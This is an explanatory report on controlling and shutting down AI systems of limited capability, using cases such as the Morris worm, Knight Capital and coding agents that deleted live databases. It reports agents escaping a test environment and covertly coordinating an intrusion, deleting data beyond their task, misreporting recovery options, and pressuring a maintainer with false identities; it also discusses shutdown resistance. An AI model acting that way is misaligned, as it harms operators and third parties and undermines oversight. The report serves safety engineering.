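# Whether AI systems of limited capability can be controlled and switched off

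## What control and shutdown mean, and what counts as limited capability

A common reply to worries about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people can switch it off. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) lists this as a standard rebuke to such fears, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), calls it a natural objection to arguments that AI could lead to catastrophe. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes officials at the British Foreign Office asking the same question in a discussion of the risks. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports Donald Trump's version ("We'll have a little gear. Boom."), which is that there will always be something to stop a robot with.

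How clever an AI system is and how easy it is to stop are separate facts about it. The reply relies largely on the assumption that people can watch any system that cannot outwit them, and can stop any system they can watch. This seems right for a single machine with one power cord, but it is less obviously right for software that runs in many places at once on behalf of many people.

The reply also combines three separate questions. The first is whether operators can control a system, which means keeping it within the limits they set and correcting or stopping it when it leaves them. The second is whether the system can be shut down (or "stopped", for short), which means ending both its running and its further effects. The third is whether anyone should have built it.

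An incident in July 2026 shows that the first two can occur separately. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, recounts how AI systems under test at OpenAI left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI had lost control of the systems, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. This ended the effects on Hugging Face. The systems themselves ran at OpenAI, which traced the attack to them four days later.

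A system can also be under control but hard to stop safely. A chemical plant may run within its limits for years, but halting it abruptly can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check. Operators therefore have to shut it down in a set order to reach a safe state, where they can leave it stopped without further harm. A working switch does not settle the third question, because the harm may come before anyone reaches the switch. This is the reasoning behind the precautionary rule, which forbids building or releasing a system until someone has shown it to be safe.

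### What there is to switch off

A model is a trained system that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer stores in a file. The file does nothing until a program loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and uses them to compute outputs. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular model has many instances at once across many machines.

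Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that they run only on their provider's computers. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a campaigning page from If Anyone Builds It, points out that switching off the phone on which one reads the answers does nothing to them. The provider can refuse new requests, end the processes that run the instances, or power down the servers. When the servers are powered down, the chips stop calculating and the copy of the model in their memory is lost. The file of weights stays in storage, so the provider can start the same model again later. A large service runs on many machines, and Axios notes that there is "no single plug to pull", although companies can turn off servers one by one.

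Even so, a provider has considerable control over a model it hosts. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By 1 July it had made Fable 5 available worldwide again, with an added filter. Cutting off customers does not necessarily end every instance, since a company can withdraw a product and keep running the model itself.

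Agents are more complicated. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account, so that it can take actions over many steps as well as answer. An ordinary program gives the model a task, reads its output, carries out any action the output calls for, and returns the result to the model for the next step. The program repeats this process until the task is finished or something interrupts it. Some agents only propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Others run continuously, but a person can override them.

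Under this arrangement, a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez concludes that an operator can stop an agent at the program, by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection. This works whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent cannot alter the program or find another key. The same is true for weak and strong models, but the condition is much easier to meet with a weak one.

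A stop mechanism is any technical means of shutting down an AI system, from a button to a revoked credential. The press and lawmakers usually call it a "kill switch". Some are already sold as products. According to Axios, one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account by blocking credentials. The company claims that the block holds against an agent that tries to evade it.

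None of this helps much with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Once the weights are released, the developer can shut down only its own instances. Each copy may still be trivial to stop for whoever owns the machine it runs on, but stopping every copy would require a large number of strangers to agree. *Can't we just unplug it?* largely leaves open who "we" are.

### Capability as a profile

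A system has limited capability if it falls well short of skilled humans in most of the abilities needed to act independently of its operators, even if it beats them at narrow tasks. Acting independently requires combining many abilities, such as planning over many steps, keeping track of what has already happened, noticing and recovering from mistakes, and obtaining money, accounts or computers without authorization. A system that writes excellent code can still be poor at nearly all of these.

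A single score hides this. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose drawing a profile instead. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely human scores spread around that average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

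The worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. On a mathematics competition it scored 13.20, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. This gives *z* = 1.99, or roughly the top 3% of expert humans. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives *z* = −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16% of people. The mean of the two *z* values is 0.49. A reader who saw only that mean could conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly better than people at both tasks, when it was well above the human average on one and well below it on the other.

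*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, scoring AI systems against a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Here too, the scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. The models did well wherever stored knowledge was enough and very badly at forming long-term memories, an ability that an independent agent could hardly do without.

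It is unclear how uneven abilities affect control. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape its operators, because it needs people's help where its abilities fall short. They also describe a system that has superhuman skill in one domain but too little common sense to use it safely, and that pursues a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They offer no measurements for either suggestion. The two are compatible, because a system that is unlikely to escape could still cause accidents with the access its operators gave it. For systems of limited capability, such accidents seem a more immediate concern than escape.

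Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the publications list of a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee, even though the six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch's general index of capability. Together with the July break-in, this result shows that the abilities of 2026 systems are very uneven, since they can compromise another company's infrastructure and still fall short as office staff. It would be rash to call these leading models limited, because a model can miss an employer's standard and still be far from helpless, and the break-in used some of the abilities that independence requires. The label fits better on smaller and older models, and on agents built from them for routine work, though even there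 it needs checking for each ability.

People often call such systems "modest", which usually means modest compared with the best model of the day, and the best model keeps changing. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that led the field would trail the new leader by about 28 points two years later without having become any weaker. For comparison, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months, since January 2026, a gap Epoch AI likens to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

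In data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. If the lag has stayed roughly the same, a hobbyist's "modest" model at the end of 2026 resembles the leading companies' models from around the start of that year or somewhat earlier.

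This is a reason to measure limited capability against skilled humans, who change slowly, and to measure the whole system, including the model's tools. Morris and colleagues compare models and people without tools, but acknowledge that tools could substantially change how both perform. Giving an old model a browser, long-term memory and a company's passwords may move it out of the limited class without changing its weights.

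### Two reasons why a stop can fail

If a system keeps running when it should stop, the means of stopping it may have been inadequate. There may have been no switch, the switch may have reached only part of the system, or the person who saw the danger may have been unable to use it or not thought to. Or the system itself may have interfered with the attempt to stop it.

Escalators are an everyday example of the former. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and a couple of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. The button worked, and nothing in the escalator prevented a stop. The failure lay in what has to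 happen between a hazard appearing and someone pressing the button. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

Thorstad describes telling his dog to drop something disgusting it had picked up on a walk, and the dog drops it. A less obedient dog might hear and understand the same command but swallow the thing anyway, and a louder command would not help.

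A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, but a sufficiently capable agent can take account of the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by a system that prevents or delays its own shutdown, whatever the cause. A program that ignores a stop command because of a muddled instruction counts, and so would one that had worked out that it must stay on to reach its goal. Theorists expect the second kind because staying on serves almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. They would prefer systems to show corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to preserve the operators' ability to carry them out.

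The shutdown problem, as philosophers call it, belongs entirely to this side of the distinction. Thorstad formulates it as the problem of designing agents that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last condition makes it a problem, since an agent that does nothing is easy to stop. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments and experiments show the problem to be hard in cases that threaten a catastrophe. Even if he is right, that would show only that the agent need not interfere with shutdown. It would leave open whether the switch would stop everything it needs to, and whether anyone would press it.

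A system can also be hard to switch off even if it doesn't resist. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats motives as a separate question and lists six properties that make systems hard to stop: they gain power too fast, they gain it unnoticed, they have no single point of failure, other things come to depend on them, they have defences, and they replicate and spread. Designers and customers create some of these properties without any help from the system. Engineers build in spare machines so that losing one does not interrupt the service, and a business that relies on an agent for its payroll will object to anyone switching it off, even if the agent's capabilities are limited.

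Records of actual harm support the same conclusion. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked someone with clear authority to act, while those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. The figures are rough because they cover only reported incidents and rely on machine coding, but neither of the gaps they suggest involves a system resisting its operators.

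Some agents are too easy to stop. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

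## Finding out why a limited system can be hard to control

A program with no aims of its own can still escape its operators' control if it carries out its code or instructions too fast, in too many places, or with access it should not have. The people responsible for it have to find out which of these applies, because the remedies differ. For example, a spending limit does not stop a program from copying itself onto other people's machines.

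Six causes account for most of the difficulty. The first is speed. A system can do serious harm before anyone notices and reaches the switch, even if the switch works. *Can't we just unplug it?* pairs speed with late detection, because an early warning gives people more time to stop a fast system and quick reactions make up for a late warning. Copying is a separate difficulty, because each copy is one more thing to stop. If every copy makes one more each hour, a single program becomes 1,024 after ten hours, and deleting half of them sets the spread back by only an hour.

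A goal can also be wrongly specified, so that the software follows its instruction but does not do what the instruction's author wanted. Excessive permissions give a system more access than its task needs, so an ordinary mistake can do severe damage. When a system's behaviour is opaque, operators cannot tell what it is doing or why, so they do not know what to stop. Modern AI models are especially prone to this because observing a model from outside cannot guarantee how it will behave in untested situations.

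Finally, users may come to depend on a system and oppose switching it off. The essay's author expects this to be the first of the causes to matter for AI, and thinks emotional dependence and misplaced concern for the systems' welfare may create as much pressure against switching them off as economic dependence does.

These causes usually occur together. To find the decisive one, it helps to take each in turn and ask whether the event would have stayed small without it.

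### Copying: the Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor security was on the internet, which was then used mainly by researchers. The worm got into machines through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

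To do that, Morris had to keep copies from piling up on the same machine, so the worm checked for an existing copy before installing another. Because he worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report that a copy was present, he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He also designed it to die whenever a computer shut down, typically every week or two. Those shutdowns would have cleared away the surplus copies if he had guessed the rate of reinfection correctly.

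Some rough arithmetic shows how far out he was. If other machines try to infect a computer *r* times a day, and it restarts every *d* days, the surplus copies that build up between restarts number about

*r* × *d* / 7

With one attempt a day and a weekly restart, a machine would gather one surplus copy, which nobody would notice. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) recorded more than 225 attempts on one machine at the University of Chicago between midnight and 7:30 a.m. That is about 30 an hour, or 720 a day. If every attempt had succeeded, a week at that rate would have left about 720 surplus copies. (Spafford describes the rule a little differently, with one worm in seven skipping the check, but the effect is much the same.) Machines failed long before a week had passed, and Princeton's main computer crashed under the load that night.

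The worm showed shutdown resistance under this report's broad definition, since Morris had written it to be hard to remove, but it had no goal of surviving. It applied a fixed ratio that Morris had chosen badly, and soon he could not stop it. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. explaining how to stop the worm. Overloaded machines and networks delayed the message by well over 24 hours.

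Spafford, who worked at Purdue University, could not read the mail that would have told him about the worm because his machines were too busy at 7:30. He thought the problem was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. Restarting a machine killed every copy of the worm on it, but infected neighbours could reinfect it within minutes.

Most sites were clear of the worm after two days, and it had destroyed no files, according to GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress. The GAO doubted the figure of 6,000 infected computers that the press had repeated. Someone had apparently taken an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applied it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The low cost estimate looks too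 low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000.

If the worm had not copied itself, it would have been an intrusion on one computer, and a restart would have ended it. Morris could have limited the damage by capping the number of generations or by having every copy delete itself after a fixed date. Either limit would have worked even if he misjudged how fast the worm would spread. The sites needed quicker repairs and a way to communicate that did not rely on the affected network. Researchers at Berkeley had a first repair ready before six in the morning, but many sites had already disconnected. The GAO judged that disconnecting worked in the short run but also kept news of the repairs from getting through.

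### Speed: Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software began trading out of control. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what happened that morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

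The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until it had filled the original. An old function, which Knight stopped using in 2003, had a counter that halted it when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function, which stayed on the servers. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or on/off setting, that had activated the old function. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. On that server the flag started the old function, which no longer had a counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals.

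In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight found itself holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them:

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

This is an average over the time in which the positions built up, since Knight realised the loss later.

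Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the fault, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. They could not quickly tell where these came from, because their monitoring screen displayed no limits and raised no alarms, and the account combined trades from several sources. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

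The failure lasted longer because Knight's staff couldn't easily see what was causing it, and the system's speed made it ruinous. A human trader with the same confused instructions would have placed a few duplicate orders before someone asked what was going on, whereas Knight lost an average of $10 million for every minute its staff spent looking for the cause.

An automatic cut-off would have limited the damage most. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The final long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they had grown evenly over the 45 minutes and all passed through that account, they would have crossed the limit in less than a second. A real cut-off might have reacted more slowly, but even one that took a minute would have prevented nearly all of the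 loss.

Knight already had such a cut-off for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when another system used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, a small fraction of what Knight lost from the later fault.

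### Permissions: a coding agent and a live database, 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, ran a 12-day experiment with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. The agent deleted data from his production database, the live one that a working product relies on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced, calling it "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". His confirmation makes this incident better documented than most reports of agent failures, which often rest on one customer's account.

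According to Fortune (2025), the agent's first answer to Lemkin was that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered his data by hand and concluded that the agent had either made the answer up or lacked information about the available options. Either way, an agent's account of its own failure comes from the system that failed, so operators need logs that the agent does not write and cannot edit.

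The agent's excessive permissions were decisive here, because the same deletion on a practice copy would have done Lemkin very little harm. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also acknowledged complaints about the "code freeze", an instruction to leave the software as it is. An agent can still make changes despite such an instruction, so confining it to a separate database is a more reliable way to protect the production data.

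In 2026, a similar accident happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who ran an online course platform. He was using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code when it erased the platform's live network, services and database. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation with wrong information about which resources were live and which were duplicates it could safely delete. In effect, the tool had a wrongly specified task and enough access to do serious damage. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he later restored the data.

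TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the cloud provider. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that some of his customers could not operate without the service, so their dependence increased the harm. Crane is an injured party, and he blames the agent, the cloud provider and the AI industry. The incident still shows that backups offer little protection against an agent whose credentials can delete them too.

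### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would have an explanation for these cases. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took time to spread and remained under human control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning how much it can affect the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system, and can wait until it has proved reliable in less important work.

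Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many measures lie between giving a system perfect values and having a person approve its every action. Operators can audit a system before use and monitor it afterwards. They can build in fail-safes, which put it into a safe state when something breaks, and circuit breakers, which cut it off at a set threshold. They can also grant it only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives to encourage much of this, because businesses have little use for a system they cannot control, and they want regulation to add to those incentives.

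The Knight Capital case is strong evidence for the engineering half of this argument, because the safeguards that were missing require no theory of a program's goals. A circuit breaker would have prevented most of the loss, and the SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event.

The case gives less support to their confidence in incentives. Knight stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, had lost money to a similar error less than a year before, and was subject to a rule that required controls of this sort. In its compliance review, Knight had concluded that it satisfied the rule, but it had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

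The database cases look similar. Separating test data from live data works, and Replit was able to start doing it over a weekend. Yet the following year PocketOS gave an agent access to live systems and backups, so having a good remedy available was not enough to get every company to use it.

The Morris worm fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Ordinary repairs ended the outbreak fairly quickly. But a circuit breaker has to be run by someone with authority over the system, and in 1988 nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole, which consisted of more than 500 separately run networks. Once the worm was running on strangers' machines, Morris couldn't revoke its access or lower its limits. He could only have built in controls before releasing it. Developers who publish a model's weights are in a similar position.

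The three cases also leave out what worries many critics most, because none of these programs looked for a way around an obstacle. The worm used only the methods Morris had written into it, Knight's router repeated one error, and nothing in the accounts of Replit's agent suggests that it tried to get past a barrier. If a sufficiently capable agent can act to defeat a stop, as Perez holds, the same safeguard becomes less effective as the system becomes more capable. A separate database is reliable only if the separation has no gaps, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

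Greater capability can also make control harder because people give better systems more to do. The expected loss from a task is roughly the chance of a serious mistake multiplied by the damage the system could do with the access it has. Suppose a new model makes half as many serious mistakes as the old one, and its owner responds by giving it enough access to do ten times as much damage. The expected loss is then five times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the owner chose to grant the access and that least privilege would have prevented the increase, but owners would then have to limit access just when expanding it is most profitable.

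Their view holds up fairly well for systems of limited capability. The crudest program of the three was the hardest to stop. The coding agent was far more sophisticated, but the company whose service it ran on could change what it had access to. Where a program runs, how fast it acts and what it can access explain these failures better than how clever it is. *Can't we just unplug it?* supports a similar conclusion. Its author expects commercial incentives to produce fast systems that people depend on, but expects that it will mostly be later systems that understand their own situation that hide, defend themselves and spread. The worm shows that human mistakes can cause a program to spread much sooner.

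None of this shows that the same methods will work on much stronger systems, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody has proved that advanced AI can be controlled. The operator of a limited system should check for the cause in every row below before something goes wrong, because a remedy for one cause rarely fixes another.

| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system can do serious harm in less time than staff need to notice and react | Automatic cut-offs for rate, spending or loss |
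| Copying | Nobody can list every running copy, or copies return after a restart | A cap on copies, an expiry date, and a separate channel for warnings and repairs |
| Wrongly specified goal | Results satisfy the instruction but defeat its purpose, or one setting has two meanings | A trial run on a practice copy, and a second person to check the instructions and setup |
| Excessive permissions | The system's credentials work on live data or backups that its task does not require | Separate credentials and databases, with backups out of the system's reach |
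| Opaque behaviour | Staff cannot trace an effect to its source, or must rely on the system's own explanation | Independent logs, and alarms that name the fault and the limit |
| Dependence | Users cannot manage a day without the system, or managers refuse to test a stop | A fallback that works without the system, and regular practice in using it |

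## Listing everything a shutdown has to reach

To shut down an AI system, operators have to know what to switch off. For a chatbot, that may be a single process. An agent hands out work as it runs, and that work does not stop when the agent's process ends. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop must close each of them in turn. Operators who start looking for these during an emergency will probably miss some, so they need a list beforehand.

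### Drawing the map

Building the list is mostly mechanical. The operator starts with the running instance and writes down everything it can start, instruct or unlock, then does the same for each new entry until there is nothing new to add. For example, an agent that answers customer complaints might be able to start a second agent to read attachments, add jobs to a scheduler, and use its keys to an email account and a refund service. The second agent has a key to the document store, which cannot start anything, so the operator has nothing more to list there. The scheduler starts a new copy of the first agent every morning, so if the operator ended the agent's process without checking the scheduler, the agent would be running again the next day.

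| What to find | How to stop it | What remains if the operator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | Turn off whatever restarts them automatically, then end each process | A forgotten or restarted instance carries on with the task |
| Agents that the first agent started | End each one under its own identity | They go on following the first agent's instructions |
| Credentials, including open sessions | Revoke them at the service that accepts them, and close open sessions separately | Any surviving instance can still act, and so can anyone who has copied the key |
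| Queued or scheduled actions | Pause the queue, then cancel or approve each item | Actions take place minutes or months later |
| Connected services | Close the agent's account, and remove any rules it set up there | The service completes orders it has accepted and keeps applying the agent's rules |
| Backups | Keep the data, but remove the agent's settings and keys before restoring anything | A routine restore brings the agent back with its old schedule |
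| Copies of the weights | Delete or lock away each file, and ask other holders to do the same | Someone can start the model again |

Credentials need particular care because revoking one may not take effect at once. Some services check a password and then issue a pass that stays valid for a fixed time. If the service does not check the password again, revoking it only stops the agent from getting another pass. An agent that makes six requests a minute can still make up to 360 requests if its pass has an hour left, or 30 if it has five minutes left.

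Official advice covers much of what a shutdown has to reach. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice counts every key and open session an agent can use as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a malfunction could damage. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC also wants credentials to expire as soon as is workable and each agent to have its own identity. If an agent works under an engineer's account instead, nobody can revoke its access without locking out the engineer, and the logs do not show which of them did what.

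The NCSC also says operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that this may require restricting its network access and cutting its link to the model as well as ending its process. Without new output from the model, the agent's program cannot choose a next step, but it may finish the one it is on. Blocking its network access stops it from reaching anyone else's systems, though it can still delete files on its own machine. Neither measure cancels requests that an outside service has already accepted.

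Turner describes a four-level scale for network access, from no restrictions to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Stricter levels shorten the list of things to shut down, because an agent cannot leave anything running in a place it cannot reach. Organisations can also give agents less to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value.

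A map based only on a system's design can be wrong. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were running in a test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. Perez reports that they found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. A map based on the test's design would have shown no links between them. Agents of limited capability are much less likely to set up such a channel, but a shared folder or inbox can connect them by accident.

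Developers' documents may not help much either. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which 135 of 240 safety-related entries had no public information, and developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features. Operators can learn more by running a drill on a practice copy, in which they have the agent schedule a harmless email, start a helper and open a session, then stop the agent and watch what still happens.

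### Why some stops need an order

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator needs only a button, because anyone nearby can see the danger and halting is generally safe. A sudden halt can still throw riders off their feet, so for ordinary stops engineers use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its emergency buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

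A process plant, such as a refinery, must be shut down in sequence because an abrupt halt is itself dangerous. Engineers plan the order in advance and build several layers of protection. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that is not enough, sensors trigger automatic shutdown valves. Relief valves and physical containment handle whatever the shutdown valves don't stop.

Stopping a train safely takes coordination. The passenger who pulls the alarm knows about the danger, the driver operates the brakes, and the controllers have to account for the trains behind. If a train stops without the controllers' knowledge, it can put those trains at risk.

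Shutting down an agentic AI system can require several organisations to act in the right order. The developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the computers can each stop only part of the system. A sufficiently capable agent may also work around a shutdown, but that is probably the least pressing difficulty for systems of limited capability.

The order is meant to reach a safe state. Many plants move towards one by default, because a loss of power or signal triggers the shutdown. Software agents often have no such default. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. Perez notes that many deployed agents lack the safeguards that would undo a half-finished change. Stopping an agent that monitors a patient through a wearable sensor may leave the patient unmonitored.

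An agent is in a safe state when none of its pending actions will go ahead without a new decision by a person, its records match what has happened, and someone has taken over any work that cannot wait. The fact that the process has ended does not show that any of these conditions is met, but an operator can check each one.

An orderly shutdown takes time, and the system may do damage meanwhile. Safety standards for machinery therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. Suppose the controlled stop takes *t* minutes longer, the system does *h* worth of damage per minute, and an abrupt halt would itself do *a* worth of damage. The abrupt halt is better when

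*h* × *t* > *a*

Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost an average of $10.2 million a minute. Taking ten extra minutes for an orderly shutdown would have cost about $102 million, so it would have been better than an abrupt halt only if the halt did more damage than that. An agent that monitors patients and sometimes files a report twice does very little harm per minute and can usually keep running until a nurse takes over.

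Nobody can estimate these quantities well during an emergency, so operators should decide beforehand which systems to cut off at once. They can often avoid the choice by stopping in two stages. First they take away the agent's permission to begin anything new, which is usually quick and which Perez calls a soft stop. Once they have dealt with its unfinished work, they revoke its identity and all its authorisations, which he calls a hard stop. This also reconciles the NCSC's advice with the lesson of the process plant, because the operator can cut the agent off at any moment but does not always have to start there.

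### Stopping an agent after it has sent a payment

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an agent to pay its invoices. At 10:00 the agent outputs an instruction to pay a supplier £8,000. The program around it sends this to the bank, which accepts it and will process it at 10:15. The agent also sets up a monthly payment of £500 for a maintenance contract, emails the supplier to say the money is coming, and gives a second agent 20 more invoices to prepare. At 10:05 a bookkeeper notices that the £8,000 invoice is a forgery and ends the agent's process.

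This stops the agent from reading more invoices or sending the bank new instructions, but it does not stop anything the agent has already handed over. The £8,000 payment will still go ahead at 10:15 because the instruction is in the bank's queue. The monthly payment will continue too, and if nobody notices it, the company will pay £6,000 over the next year. The second agent will keep preparing its 20 invoices, and the supplier will still believe the money is on its way.

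The bookkeeper has ten minutes to cancel the £8,000 payment. After 10:15 she has to try to get the money back, and her success may depend on whether the recipient cooperates or how fast the forger moves it. If she had stopped the agent at 9:59, there would have been nothing to cancel. The effect of stopping the agent depends on how far the payment has gone.

The order of her steps matters as well. Revoking the agent's banking credential does not cancel a payment the bank has already accepted. If the company has only that one credential, revoking it first would lock her out of the account before she could cancel the payment. She should have separate access to the account. She should cancel the pending payment, pause the second agent, and then check the bank's list of future payments for anything else the agent set up.

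Stopping the agent can also cause an error. Suppose it records each payment in the company's accounts after sending it, and the bookkeeper stops it between the two steps. The accounts then show a genuine invoice as unpaid, and whoever takes over may pay it again. The company can guard against this by giving every payment a unique reference and having the bank or its own software reject a second payment with the same reference.

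A simpler safeguard is to let the agent prepare payments but require a person to release them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a similar limit, in which a purchasing agent may have permission to compare offers but not to place an order. With this safeguard, the forged invoice would have waited in a queue under the company's control, and there would have been no payment to recover once the agent was stopped at 10:05.

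Some of an agent's effects don't depend on a queue and can remain after it is stopped. According to Eurasia Review, in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an advanced agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The test deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents behave like this. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, stopping the agent would not have removed it.

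### Six ways a stop can fail

The first of Perez's six scenarios closely resembles the payment example. An agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and undoing completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In the second, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The obvious remedy is a switch on the oven that anyone can use, but a map that lists only accounts and programs would leave out that switch.

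In the third scenario, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent succeeds but does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply. Perez points out that a bloom of microbes shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026, so a loss on that scale can happen without AI. A map should therefore include whatever depends on the system, along with a substitute that works without it.

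In the other three scenarios, the difficulty is mostly in deciding to stop. An office assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps, none of which would justify a halt. A pilot continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require abandoning it and trying again. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of such approaches. In the most extreme case, a system with its own objective gets past a safeguard on another model and uses that model to cause a catastrophe. There may be little evidence to justify stopping the system, and it may resist.

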